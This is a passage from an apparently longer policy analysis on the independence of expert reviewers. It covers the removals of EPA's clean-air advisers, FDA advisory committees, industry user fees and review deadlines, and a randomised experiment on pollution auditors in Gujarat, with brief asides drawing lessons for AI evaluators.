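Congress provided for the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) in 1977. The Clean Air Act requires it to have seven members, including a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air-pollution agency. The EPA is supposed to review each air-pollution limit every five years. When the agency proposes a limit, it must summarise CASAC's recommendations and explain any important departure from them. The EPA's administrator makes the decision, but the reasons go on a public record that a court can examine.

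This duty has changed at least one limit. In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, although CASAC had recommended 13 to 14. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the limit back to the EPA because the agency had not adequately explained why that level protected public health, and in 2012 the EPA cut the limit to 12.

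An administrator who has CASAC's support is much safer in court, and the administrator also appoints CASAC's members. *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer's article on Mondaq, slightly overstates this protection when it calls consistency with CASAC's advice "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review". In 2013 the same appeals court upheld an ozone health limit looser than CASAC had recommended, partly because the committee had not made clear how much of its advice was science and how much was policy judgement.

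### The ban on grant-holders

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, barred anyone holding an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's 22 advisory committees. He argued that members who took the agency's money could not advise it independently. According to the EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), members of three committees, including CASAC, had received more than $77 million in grants over three years while serving.

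Pruitt was right to worry about funding independence, because a professor whose laboratory depends on EPA grants has a reason not to annoy the EPA. But the agency already had safeguards against this. It awarded grants through competitions with outside peer review, and the advisory committees had no say in who won. Members disclosed their finances and withdrew from discussions of their own research, and the public minutes recorded each withdrawal.

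The ban was also selective. It exempted state, tribal and local government bodies that held EPA grants, although they depended on the same agency for money. People employed by polluting industries could still serve under federal ethics rules that let advisers work on general standards affecting their employer only as one company among many. A drug company's chemist, for example, can help write general standards for vaccine trials. Grant-holders had served on EPA committees under the same rule until Pruitt withdrew that allowance from them.

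A steel company's scientist also has a conflict of interest, because the company can save money if the EPA adopts a looser limit. A defender could reply that Pruitt wanted advisers to be independent of the EPA, and that this scientist is. But a rule aimed at only one kind of conflict can tilt a committee even if each exclusion seems reasonable.

Some advisers had to choose between their research grants and their advisory seats. Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, gave up co-leading a $3 million study of air pollution and health to stay on the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). The EPA did not reappoint her when her term ended. Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, kept his grant, and the EPA removed him from a panel on particle pollution.

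The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) compares the committees' membership just before Trump's inauguration with their membership in March 2018. On the Science Advisory Board, which advises the EPA on a wider range of regulations, the share of academics fell from 77% to 50%. On the Board of Scientific Counselors, which advises on the agency's research, it fell from 11 of 17 members (65%) to 3 of 15 (20%). Over the same months after President Obama took office in 2009, the academic share of both boards barely changed.

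These figures can't isolate the effect of the ban, which had been in force for only five months of the period. Some members of the Board of Scientific Counselors had also reached their term limit. But the EPA told GAO that it had intentionally cut the academic share of the Science Advisory Board because it thought a board with so many academics was unbalanced. Federal law requires a fair balance of views, but it is doubtful that academics count as one view, since they don't share an employer or a financial stake in the outcome, as a single industry's representatives often do.

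GAO also found that when the EPA appointed 20 members to CASAC and the Science Advisory Board, it skipped the step in which career staff normally write down whom they recommend and why. Political leaders instead asked for briefings and chose from the full list of nominees. The EPA called this a more rigorous process, but it gave the auditors no documents from the briefings, so nobody outside the agency could compare the staff's recommendations with the leaders' choices.

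### The panel that met without the EPA

CASAC's seven members can't cover all the research on particle pollution, which ranges from atmospheric chemistry to heart disease, so the committee had long worked with larger panels of specialists. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, who had replaced Pruitt, disbanded the particle panel of about two dozen experts and dropped plans for one on ozone. He could do this easily because neither the Clean Air Act nor CASAC's charter mentions such panels, according to E&E News' *Wheeler hands ‘YUGE win’ to foes of science panels*. Harvard Law School reports that the EPA had also replaced all of CASAC's members by the end of that year.

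Even some of the new members objected. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Air Pollution* reports that Mark Frampton, a retired lung specialist Wheeler had just appointed, asked him to restore the panel immediately. CASAC as a whole later asked for the panel back. Wheeler refused, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Summary of Draft PA on PM Nov. 2019* (2019), and in September 2019 he named a pool of outside experts CASAC could consult.

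A month later, 20 of the dismissed panel members met for two days as the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that was suing the EPA over Pruitt's ban, hosted the meeting. The panel reviewed the draft assessment that the EPA's staff had prepared for CASAC. Common Dreams (2019) reported that the panel "unequivocally found" that the limits on fine particles did not protect public health.

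The official committee reached the opposite conclusion. The EPA's staff had suggested tightening the annual limit, but in November 2019 CASAC advised Wheeler in a draft letter to keep the existing one, according to Mitchell Williams' *Particulate Matter (PM) Standards* (2019). A minority of members sided with the staff. The main dispute was over what the evidence could prove. Many studies had found more deaths where particle levels were higher, even below the existing limit. CASAC's chair, the risk consultant Tony Cox, argued that these associations didn't establish that cutting pollution further would save lives. The independent panel thought the results were consistent enough across different places and methods to justify acting.

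| Who | Annual limit on fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 2019 | 12 | 35 |
| Independent panel, 2019 | 8 to 10 | 25 to 30 |
| Official CASAC, 2019 | Keep 12 (minority disagreed) | Keep 35 |
| EPA decision, 2020 | 12 | 35 |
| New CASAC, 2022 | Majority 8 to 10, minority 10 to 11 | Majority 25 to 30, minority keep 35 |
| EPA decision, 2024 | 9 | 35 |

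Reilly's *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help* (2019) reported that the panel's chair, Chris Frey, and his colleagues hoped judges would read their advice even if Wheeler ignored it. But the EPA's special duty to explain departures applied only to CASAC's advice. The EPA kept both limits in its final rule of December 2020, *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter*, and could cite the majority of its official advisers in support. It had to respond to the panel's objections only as it would to any other significant public comment.

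The panel's independence had limits too. The administration its members were criticising had removed them from their posts, and their host wanted stricter rules. But the EPA itself had chosen the members as experts before the dispute began, and they published their reasoning for others to check.

### Why the courts struck down the ban

Three federal courts ruled against Pruitt's ban in early 2020. The EPA had argued that judges could not review the ban, because advisers serve at the pleasure of whoever appoints them. All three courts rejected that argument, for somewhat different reasons.

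In February, Judge Denise Cote in New York held that the ban was "arbitrary and capricious" because the EPA had given no reason for abandoning its long practice of letting grant-holders serve (Cote (2020), in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*). In April she cancelled the ban, noting that the agency's record offered no basis for finding that grants had biased anyone's advice. But she did not require the EPA to reopen any committee's membership, so the scientists it had removed did not get their seats back.

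In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, the appeals court in Boston held that courts could enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirements for fair balance and protection from inappropriate influence, at least in clear cases (Kayatta, 2020). An agency could not, for example, fill a committee only with people paid by the businesses it regulates. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the ban had broken the Act.

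In the third ruling, *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Andrew Wheeler* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit faulted the EPA for ignoring its own earlier conclusion, and the federal ethics office's, that grant-holders could give independent advice. The EPA had also failed to seek the ethics office's approval for a stricter rule. But the court said the agency could exclude grant-holders in future if it explained why and followed the right process.

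The rulings therefore protected scientists from an unexplained rule, but gave no individual adviser a right to stay. They came only after the ban had been in force for more than two years and CASAC had finished advising on the particle limits.

### Two more clear-outs

In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of CASAC and the Science Advisory Board. He said the previous administration had deprived CASAC of expertise by scrapping its specialist panels. He also said it had bypassed the normal selection process, as GAO had found. He invited the dismissed members to reapply, and two of Trump's appointees returned to CASAC, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. Sheppard became CASAC's chair.

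Regan had better evidence of a flawed process than Pruitt had of bias, but he could have fixed the process without firing everyone, by restoring the panels at once and filling seats with properly documented appointments as they became vacant. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* calls the 2021 dismissals a move "of little precedent and dubious legality". The association, a conservative academic group, has ties to Cox and to Stanley Young, a statistician whom Regan removed from the Science Advisory Board.

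Regan also restored a particle panel, and several members of the independent panel joined it. Critics could fairly say that he had picked people who had already published the answer he wanted. But all seven members of the new CASAC, including the two Trump appointees, agreed in 2022 that the annual limit was too loose, though they disagreed about how far to cut it. In 2024 the EPA set the annual limit at 9 micrograms per cubic meter. It kept the 24-hour limit at 35 against the majority's advice, so the Act required it to publish its reasons.

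On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed both committees again. It told members by email that it was "resetting" the committees, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Some members had served for only four months. The EPA later said it wanted to reverse the "politicization" of the committees under Biden. It did not publish evidence against particular members.

CASAC then had no members for more than 13 months. In March 2026, Administrator Lee Zeldin named seven, including Young and Cox, who is again chair. The others are an eye doctor, officials from the Texas and Indiana environmental agencies, and employees of the steelmaker Nucor and of Orion Engineered Carbons, which makes carbon black, a fine powder used in tyres. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of the seven is an academic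 researcher, although many academics had been nominated.

Zeldin said the two state officials would give the EPA's state partners a stronger voice. The EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) does not identify which appointee is the required member of the National Academy of Sciences. The eye doctor meets the requirement for a physician, which shows that such categories do little to ensure expertise in air pollution.

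The committee held its first public meeting in July 2026, and reviews of the limits on lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides are pending. Some of the dismissed advisers have formed a rival group to do CASAC's work outside the government, according to E&E News' *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*. As in 2019, the EPA has no special duty to respond to the group.

### Would secure terms have helped?

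The EPA's duty to explain why it departs from its advisers' recommendations worked when the agency openly disagreed with them. In 2006 and 2024, anyone could see where it had rejected their advice, and a court found its reasons for the 2006 decision inadequate. But the duty also gave administrators a reason to replace the advisers. An administrator who rejects CASAC's advice must write a justification that may fail in court. A new committee may give advice the administrator can accept, and no law requires the EPA to explain why it replaced the old one.

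CASAC's members had terms of two or three years, but federal rules let the EPA end those terms early. If Congress had allowed removal only for cause, such as misconduct or an undisclosed conflict of interest, the mass dismissals of 2021 and 2025 would probably have been unlawful. Biden's appointees would have kept their seats for at least part of Trump's second term. Trump's first appointees could also have stayed to advise Regan on the particle limits, and the tighter limit might have come later or not at all.

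Secure terms would have done less in 2018, because the EPA remade CASAC that year largely by filling seats whose terms had run out, and the particle panel had no legal status to protect. With staggered three-year terms, two or three of the seven seats fall vacant each year, so a new administration can appoint a majority within about two years. Secure, staggered terms would therefore slow a takeover, and might carry one review through a change of government. But the current members' terms all end in 2028, before the next president takes office. If removal required cause, Zeldin's EPA could fill every seat just before leaving, and the next administration could not remove those members without cause.

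Congress could instead restrict whom the administrator may appoint. For the EPA's pesticide panel, the law requires the administrator to choose seven members from 12 nominees, six named by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation. A similar rule for CASAC would have made a committee without academic researchers much less likely. The rule would still depend on the independence of the two nominating agencies, whose directors the president appoints.

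## US drug advisers, company fees and review deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company can sell a new medicine in the United States. It asks outside committees for advice on some of the harder decisions. The FDA has no duty to these advisers comparable to that of the Environmental Protection Agency, which must explain in writing why it departs from the advice of its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. Fees from the companies whose drugs the FDA judges provide much of its drug-review budget. Congress attached review deadlines to that money, and researchers have studied whether the deadlines made decisions worse.

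### How the committees work

FDA staff can call a meeting of the relevant committee when they want advice on a drug. The company and the agency normally write separate briefing papers, which the FDA posts online at least two business days beforehand. At the meeting, both sides present their analysis and take questions, and members of the public can speak at an open hearing. The committee then votes on questions the FDA writes. Members vote simultaneously so that they can't see how colleagues voted first, and then give their votes and reasons for the record. The FDA publishes the transcript and makes the final decision itself.

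Most committee members are doctors, statisticians and other researchers, but a consumer representative and a patient representative usually vote too. The FDA can add temporary members who know the disease, so it could pick people likely to agree with it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found about as many temporary as permanent voters across 88 meetings. The FDA's eventual action matched the temporary members' recommendation 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' recommendation 80.7% of the time. Chance could easily explain that gap, so it is weak evidence that the FDA picks temporary members who will agree with it.

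Members with a financial stake in a decision normally have to sit out the meeting. The FDA can waive this rule if its need for someone's expertise outweighs the conflict of interest, and it publishes these waivers.

Since 2007 the law has also required the FDA either to consult a committee before approving any drug with a new active ingredient or to summarise in the decision letter why it did not. Such a summary is easy to write. The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to earlier research cited in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023).

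### How often the FDA departs from a vote

Daval and colleagues examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's later actions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare (88%). Earlier studies found 72% agreement for decisions on new drugs from 1997 to 2006 and 78% for votes from 2008 to 2015. Another study found 86% agreement for 133 approval decisions from 2017 to 2022.

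The direction of the disagreements depends on how long researchers wait before counting. The table gives the results for votes on new drugs. The later count leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced.

| Committee's vote | FDA action one year later | FDA action by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | Had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

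After one year, the FDA was usually the stricter side when it disagreed with its advisers. It had not yet approved 22 drugs they supported, and had approved eight they opposed. By November 2022 the pattern had reversed. Five drugs the advisers supported were still unapproved, and the FDA had approved 20 they opposed. This helps explain why the study of 2008 to 2015, which stopped counting after a year, found that the FDA was more often stricter than its advisers.

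When the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, the median wait was 700 days, long enough for a company to run another trial, so many of these late approvals probably weren't simple overrulings. But the agency usually didn't ask the committee about the new evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs in 12 years and approved all eight. In two other cases, the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, advisers voted to wait for trial results, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived.

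*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this research, suggests that the FDA tries to protect its reputation by not reconvening committees before controversial reversals. Counts of meetings can't establish that motive, and the agency may skip meetings because preparing for them takes a lot of staff time. The high rate of agreement between the FDA and its advisers is just as hard to interpret. The advisers may persuade the FDA, or they may predict what it was going to do anyway. The FDA may also choose the members and word the questions to get the answer it wants.

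### The approval of aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, the clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent committee found that they were unlikely to succeed. When the company analysed a fuller dataset, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial, with almost the same design, showed no benefit. Many patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain.

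That May, Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, discussed the results with Biogen's head of research at a conference. The FDA and Biogen then formed a working group to analyse the data together. Over the following year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce.

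Eleven outside advisers considered aducanumab on 6 November 2020. The FDA asked whether the successful trial, on its own, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The agency then asked whether, given all the other evidence, that trial could reasonably serve as the main proof of effectiveness. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain. The advisers were more open to a claim that the drug affected the biology of the disease, with five voting yes and six uncertain.

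On 7 April 2021 a council of senior FDA staff also viewed ordinary approval unfavourably. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead. This route lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA chose the reduction in plaque as the surrogate and approved aducanumab on 7 June. Before switching routes, it had considered ordinary approval for nine months and accelerated approval for about three weeks.

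The FDA never asked the advisory committee about accelerated approval. Dunn had told members in November that the agency was not using plaque as a surrogate for effectiveness. Three members resigned within days of the approval. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Kesselheim is also one of the Daval study's four authors, which may matter to readers weighing its criticism of the FDA, although the study's data are public.

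Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage, and the FDA narrowed it a month later. Several large hospitals refused to give the drug. Biogen earned just $3 million from it in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, which the FDA had given it until August 2029 to complete. The company said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

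The FDA was entitled to disagree with its advisers, and patients had no other drug that was said to slow the disease. The agency's choice of plaque clearance as a surrogate also looks more reasonable now than it did in 2021. In a trial of lecanemab, a similar antibody, reported in 2022, plaque clearance was accompanied by a modest slowing of decline. But the FDA didn't have that result when it approved aducanumab, and success with one antibody doesn't establish that another works.

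### What the public record revealed

Outsiders could see much of the problem before the approval. The briefing papers included a review by an FDA statistician who disagreed with the neuroscience office. They also showed that the FDA and Biogen had written the main document together, which the agency had previously done only for cancer drugs on which its staff broadly agreed. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, complained about the collaboration a month after the advisers met, and its letters prompted an internal FDA review. Once the FDA approved the drug, anyone could compare the agency's reasons with the transcript of the meeting and see that the advisers had never considered the argument the agency relied on. Hospitals and insurers could weigh the same evidence themselves.

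The meeting transcript didn't show how the FDA and Biogen had prepared for the meeting. Congressional staff needed 18 months and more than 500,000 pages of documents to find that out. In October 2020, for instance, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph drafted by the FDA into Biogen's section of the joint document, where readers would have taken it for Biogen's own words. A rule requiring the FDA to publish its assessments from before and after its talks with a company, as METR did in May 2026, would have exposed this kind of edit. The congressional staff couldn't count every contact, because the FDA had no clear record of its informal dealings with Biogen.

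The FDA's internal review was milder than the congressional report. It found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen filed its application were inappropriate, but concluded that the joint document was a mistake when FDA offices disagreed so strongly. Biogen quoted the first finding in its defence, while the FDA said it had already begun to make changes, according to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*. After examining 24 accelerated approvals, the health department's inspector general raised concerns in January 2025 about how the FDA had handled three of them, including Aduhelm's.

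### Financial ties and votes

In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared the votes of nearly 1,400 advisers from 1997 to 2011 with their declared interests. (She later led the study of conflicts among vaccine advisers, publishing as Genevieve Kanter.) Members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it as members without ties, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds.

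A member without ties had roughly a 52% chance of siding with the company. The chance was about 62% for a member with a tie only to that company and 84% for one who advised only that company. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

One possible reason is that an expert who works for several companies depends less on any one of them. These experts may also have a stake in a competing drug, which would give them a reason to vote against the one under review. The study couldn't prove that ties changed anyone's vote, because a researcher who already believes in a company's drug is more likely to work for the company. Still, a rule that only counts ties would treat the experts with the most ties as the greatest risk, and on this evidence they weren't. AI evaluators with only one big client should worry more than those that work for several competing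 developers.

Advisers' ties to drug companies can also be indirect. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11% of the meetings, the group had received money that year from the maker of the drug under review. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug-company donors when they couldn't find a donor list.

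Under the FDA's draft guidance, such a tie is an "appearance issue" and doesn't automatically exclude the member. The agency can let the member take part under a second kind of waiver. It issues these waivers at 27% of meetings and has never published them. About 2% of the disclosure form covers these issues, under the heading "Other Involvements", and the instructions don't mention advocacy groups.

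Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these representatives voted differently. The consumer representative had such a tie at 89% of meetings of the committee on nervous-system drugs, the highest share among the committees. The same committee gave aducanumab almost no support.

### Who pays for drug review

In the late 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug, and AIDS activists and others protested. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which charged drug companies fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. A company now pays a fee when it applies to sell a drug, which is about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026 if the application includes clinical data. It also pays an annual fee for each prescription drug it has on the market.

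Company fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In recent years, these fees have paid for about two-thirds of all the FDA's work on human drugs.

Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts that critics warned from the start that the FDA would become too dependent on the industry. In an Indian experiment, pollution auditors reported more accurately once factories stopped choosing and paying them. But a drug company, unlike an issuer that pays for its own rating, can't hire another American regulator if it expects a harsh review, and it owes the application fee whatever the FDA decides.

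The annual fees give the FDA little financial reason to approve more drugs, even though companies pay them only on drugs they are allowed to sell. The law sets a target for the total the FDA collects, and the agency adjusts the annual fee to reach it, so another approval mostly divides the same sum among more products.

The industry as a whole has more influence than any one company. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with drug companies over what the agency will do in return for the fees. Individual reviewers have nothing to gain from approving a particular drug, but the agency's leaders need an agreement that the industry will support in Congress.

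Fees also gave the FDA limited protection from politicians. In April 2025 the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees as part of the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. The department said it had spared drug reviewers, although they rely on many of the colleagues who lost their jobs. In July 2026 a senior Democrat was still seeking an investigation into the effects of the cuts, according to *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

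### Approvals just before the deadline

In return, the industry mainly got faster decisions, because the FDA agreed to decide on most applications by a deadline. Since the law was revised in 1997, the agency has aimed to finish 90% of standard reviews within 10 months and urgent ones within six. AI testers would consider either period generous. The FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, so the deadlines don't formally favour approval. But a reviewer who runs out of time and still has doubts must either approve the drug anyway or keep what may be a good medicine from patients.

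Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues examined approval times for new drugs going back to 1950. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that approvals had begun to bunch in the two months before review deadlines. About 14% of the drugs approved in those two months later left the market for safety reasons or acquired a black-box warning, the FDA's most prominent, compared with 3% of other drugs.

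The FDA objected that its own records showed different approval times for some of the drugs. This criticism was serious because an error of a few weeks could put a drug in the wrong group. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, also denied that deadlines affected safety, saying "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready" (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, set out the agency's objections in a letter to the journal.

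Carpenter accepted that there were errors, corrected them and added newer data. The revised figures, which Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports, cover drugs approved from 1993 to 2005:

| Approved | Drugs | Later had a severe safety problem | Original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the deadline | 88 | 15% | 14% |
| At any other time | 226 | 5% | 3% |

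The ratio between the two groups was nearly 5 before the correction and 3 after it. Because the percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.5. The result has held up under one serious check, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

Another possible explanation is that drugs approved just before the deadline were riskier to begin with, because reviewers take longer over difficult drugs. That probably accounts for some of the difference. But the comparison group included drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline, and if difficulty were the whole explanation, those drugs should have had many safety problems as well.

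Faster reviews also got useful drugs to patients sooner. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that the fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by speeding access, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Even if Carpenter is right, that doesn't mean the FDA should go back to two-year reviews. Letting reviewers extend a deadline when they have specific unanswered questions would keep most of the benefit.

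### Speed as a favour

The FDA has since tried much shorter deadlines. In June 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, announced vouchers that would cut some reviews from 10 to 12 months to one or two. A drug could qualify by serving one of five national priorities, including affordability and US manufacturing. FDA staff reviewed the evidence, and a council then discussed their recommendation with the agency's leaders.

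By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months early (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The agency said the usual standards for safety and effectiveness applied. Nobody can yet repeat Carpenter's analysis on these drugs, because serious side effects can take years to emerge.

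The standard review deadlines depend on what a drug is for, but the vouchers let officials choose particular companies' products for faster review. The programme drew scrutiny over whether it favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands for lower prices. A company hoping for a voucher has a reason to please the White House as well as to produce good data.

In November Reuters reported that the FDA had quietly shelved the scheme, which had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, but the health department said the pilot was continuing. According to McGovern's summary of the Reuters report, career scientists were again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still under review.

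### Committees and rejection letters since 2025

The FDA changed its use of outside advice several times over the same period. In April 2025 Makary said that drug company employees would no longer serve on advisory committees where the law allowed the agency to exclude them, and that patients and caregivers would have a larger role. Industry representatives had been open about their employers and had no vote. Patient representatives can vote, and Kanter and Mankowitz found that these representatives' links to company-funded groups often go undisclosed.

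That summer the FDA also held public panels with hand-picked experts on subjects such as hormone treatment for menopause. These panels met outside the advisory-committee system, without its formal votes or published conflict checks. In November 2025 the agency announced it would remove prominent warnings from the hormone products.

George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug evaluation, said in September 2025 that he wanted to stop asking committees about individual drugs. The agency hasn't stopped entirely. In July 2026 a committee met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to another issue of RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new committee members. The FDA's leaders may not stay long enough to decide how to use the new members. Kyle Diamantas, who took over when Makary left, resigned effective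 4 December, and Sara Brenner became the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

Another meeting, in July 2026, showed how little disclosure can achieve when nobody outside the agency has the power to fix the problem it reveals. The FDA asked a panel whether to ease restrictions on several peptides (short chains of amino acids) that Health Secretary Kennedy favours and the agency has not approved as drugs. More than three weeks earlier, the Associated Press had reported from the published meeting materials that the panel would include people who promoted peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). FDA staff also raised concerns about conflicts internally. The meeting went ahead, and the panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantial evidence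 that they were safe or worked (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

The FDA has been more ambitious about publishing its rejections. When it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the reasons. It used to keep these letters confidential and leave companies to describe them. FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or 14% (Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*). This is a good reason to be cautious about verdicts that the public hears only from the company concerned, as happened with CAISI's opinion of Fable 5.

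In July 2025 the FDA released about 200 letters, all for drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 for drugs it had not approved and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them, according to RAPS. In *Radical Transparency, Act II*, Wicks and Butler (2025) called this a significant change of policy. Dickos and Butler (2026) point out in *CRL Release Update* that the FDA made the change without the public notice and comment that lawyers expected, which left it open to challenge.

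In April 2026, an unnamed drug company challenged the FDA's publication of complete response letters, asking the agency to warn companies before publishing a letter and give them 10 days to object (BioSpace). The agency stopped publishing the letters that month but did not confirm the pause until July, Fierce Biotech reported. Days later it released 14 more and said it would keep publishing "appropriately redacted" letters. It appeared to have stopped again by 12 November, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

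The company's request was reasonable in itself, since a letter can contain trade secrets. Redaction also takes staff time, and Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, gave that as his reason for not publishing the letters. But because the FDA had adopted the policy by announcement, it could suspend the policy without explanation. Congress is due to renew the fee law by the end of September 2027, and could use the renewal to require publication and fund the staff who redact the letters.

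## Pollution auditors and credit raters paid by those they judge

Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, but they can't take an application to a more lenient regulator. For years, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could look for a lenient pollution auditor, because the law required them to buy an audit and let them choose who did it. In 2009 four economists and the state's pollution regulator began an experiment that changed who picked the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. The experiment is unusually good evidence on issuer-pays systems, in which those being judged pay the judge, because chance decided which factories faced the new rules and the researchers had the pollution measured independently.

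### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's state government over factory waste in an irrigation canal. The next year the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

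The scheme had respectable safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify firms that filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that an audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants said the price could be as low as 10,000 (about $200). Collecting and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings. The board thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court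 to scrap the scheme because the board ignored the results. The court refused in 2010 and told the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly put half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. After they dropped plants that turned out not to need an audit, 473 remained, with 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

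- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks, repeating 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots with the same methods, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

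Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning their auditors. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, so the researchers could compare how the same firm behaved under each.

### Fewer false reports, and less pollution

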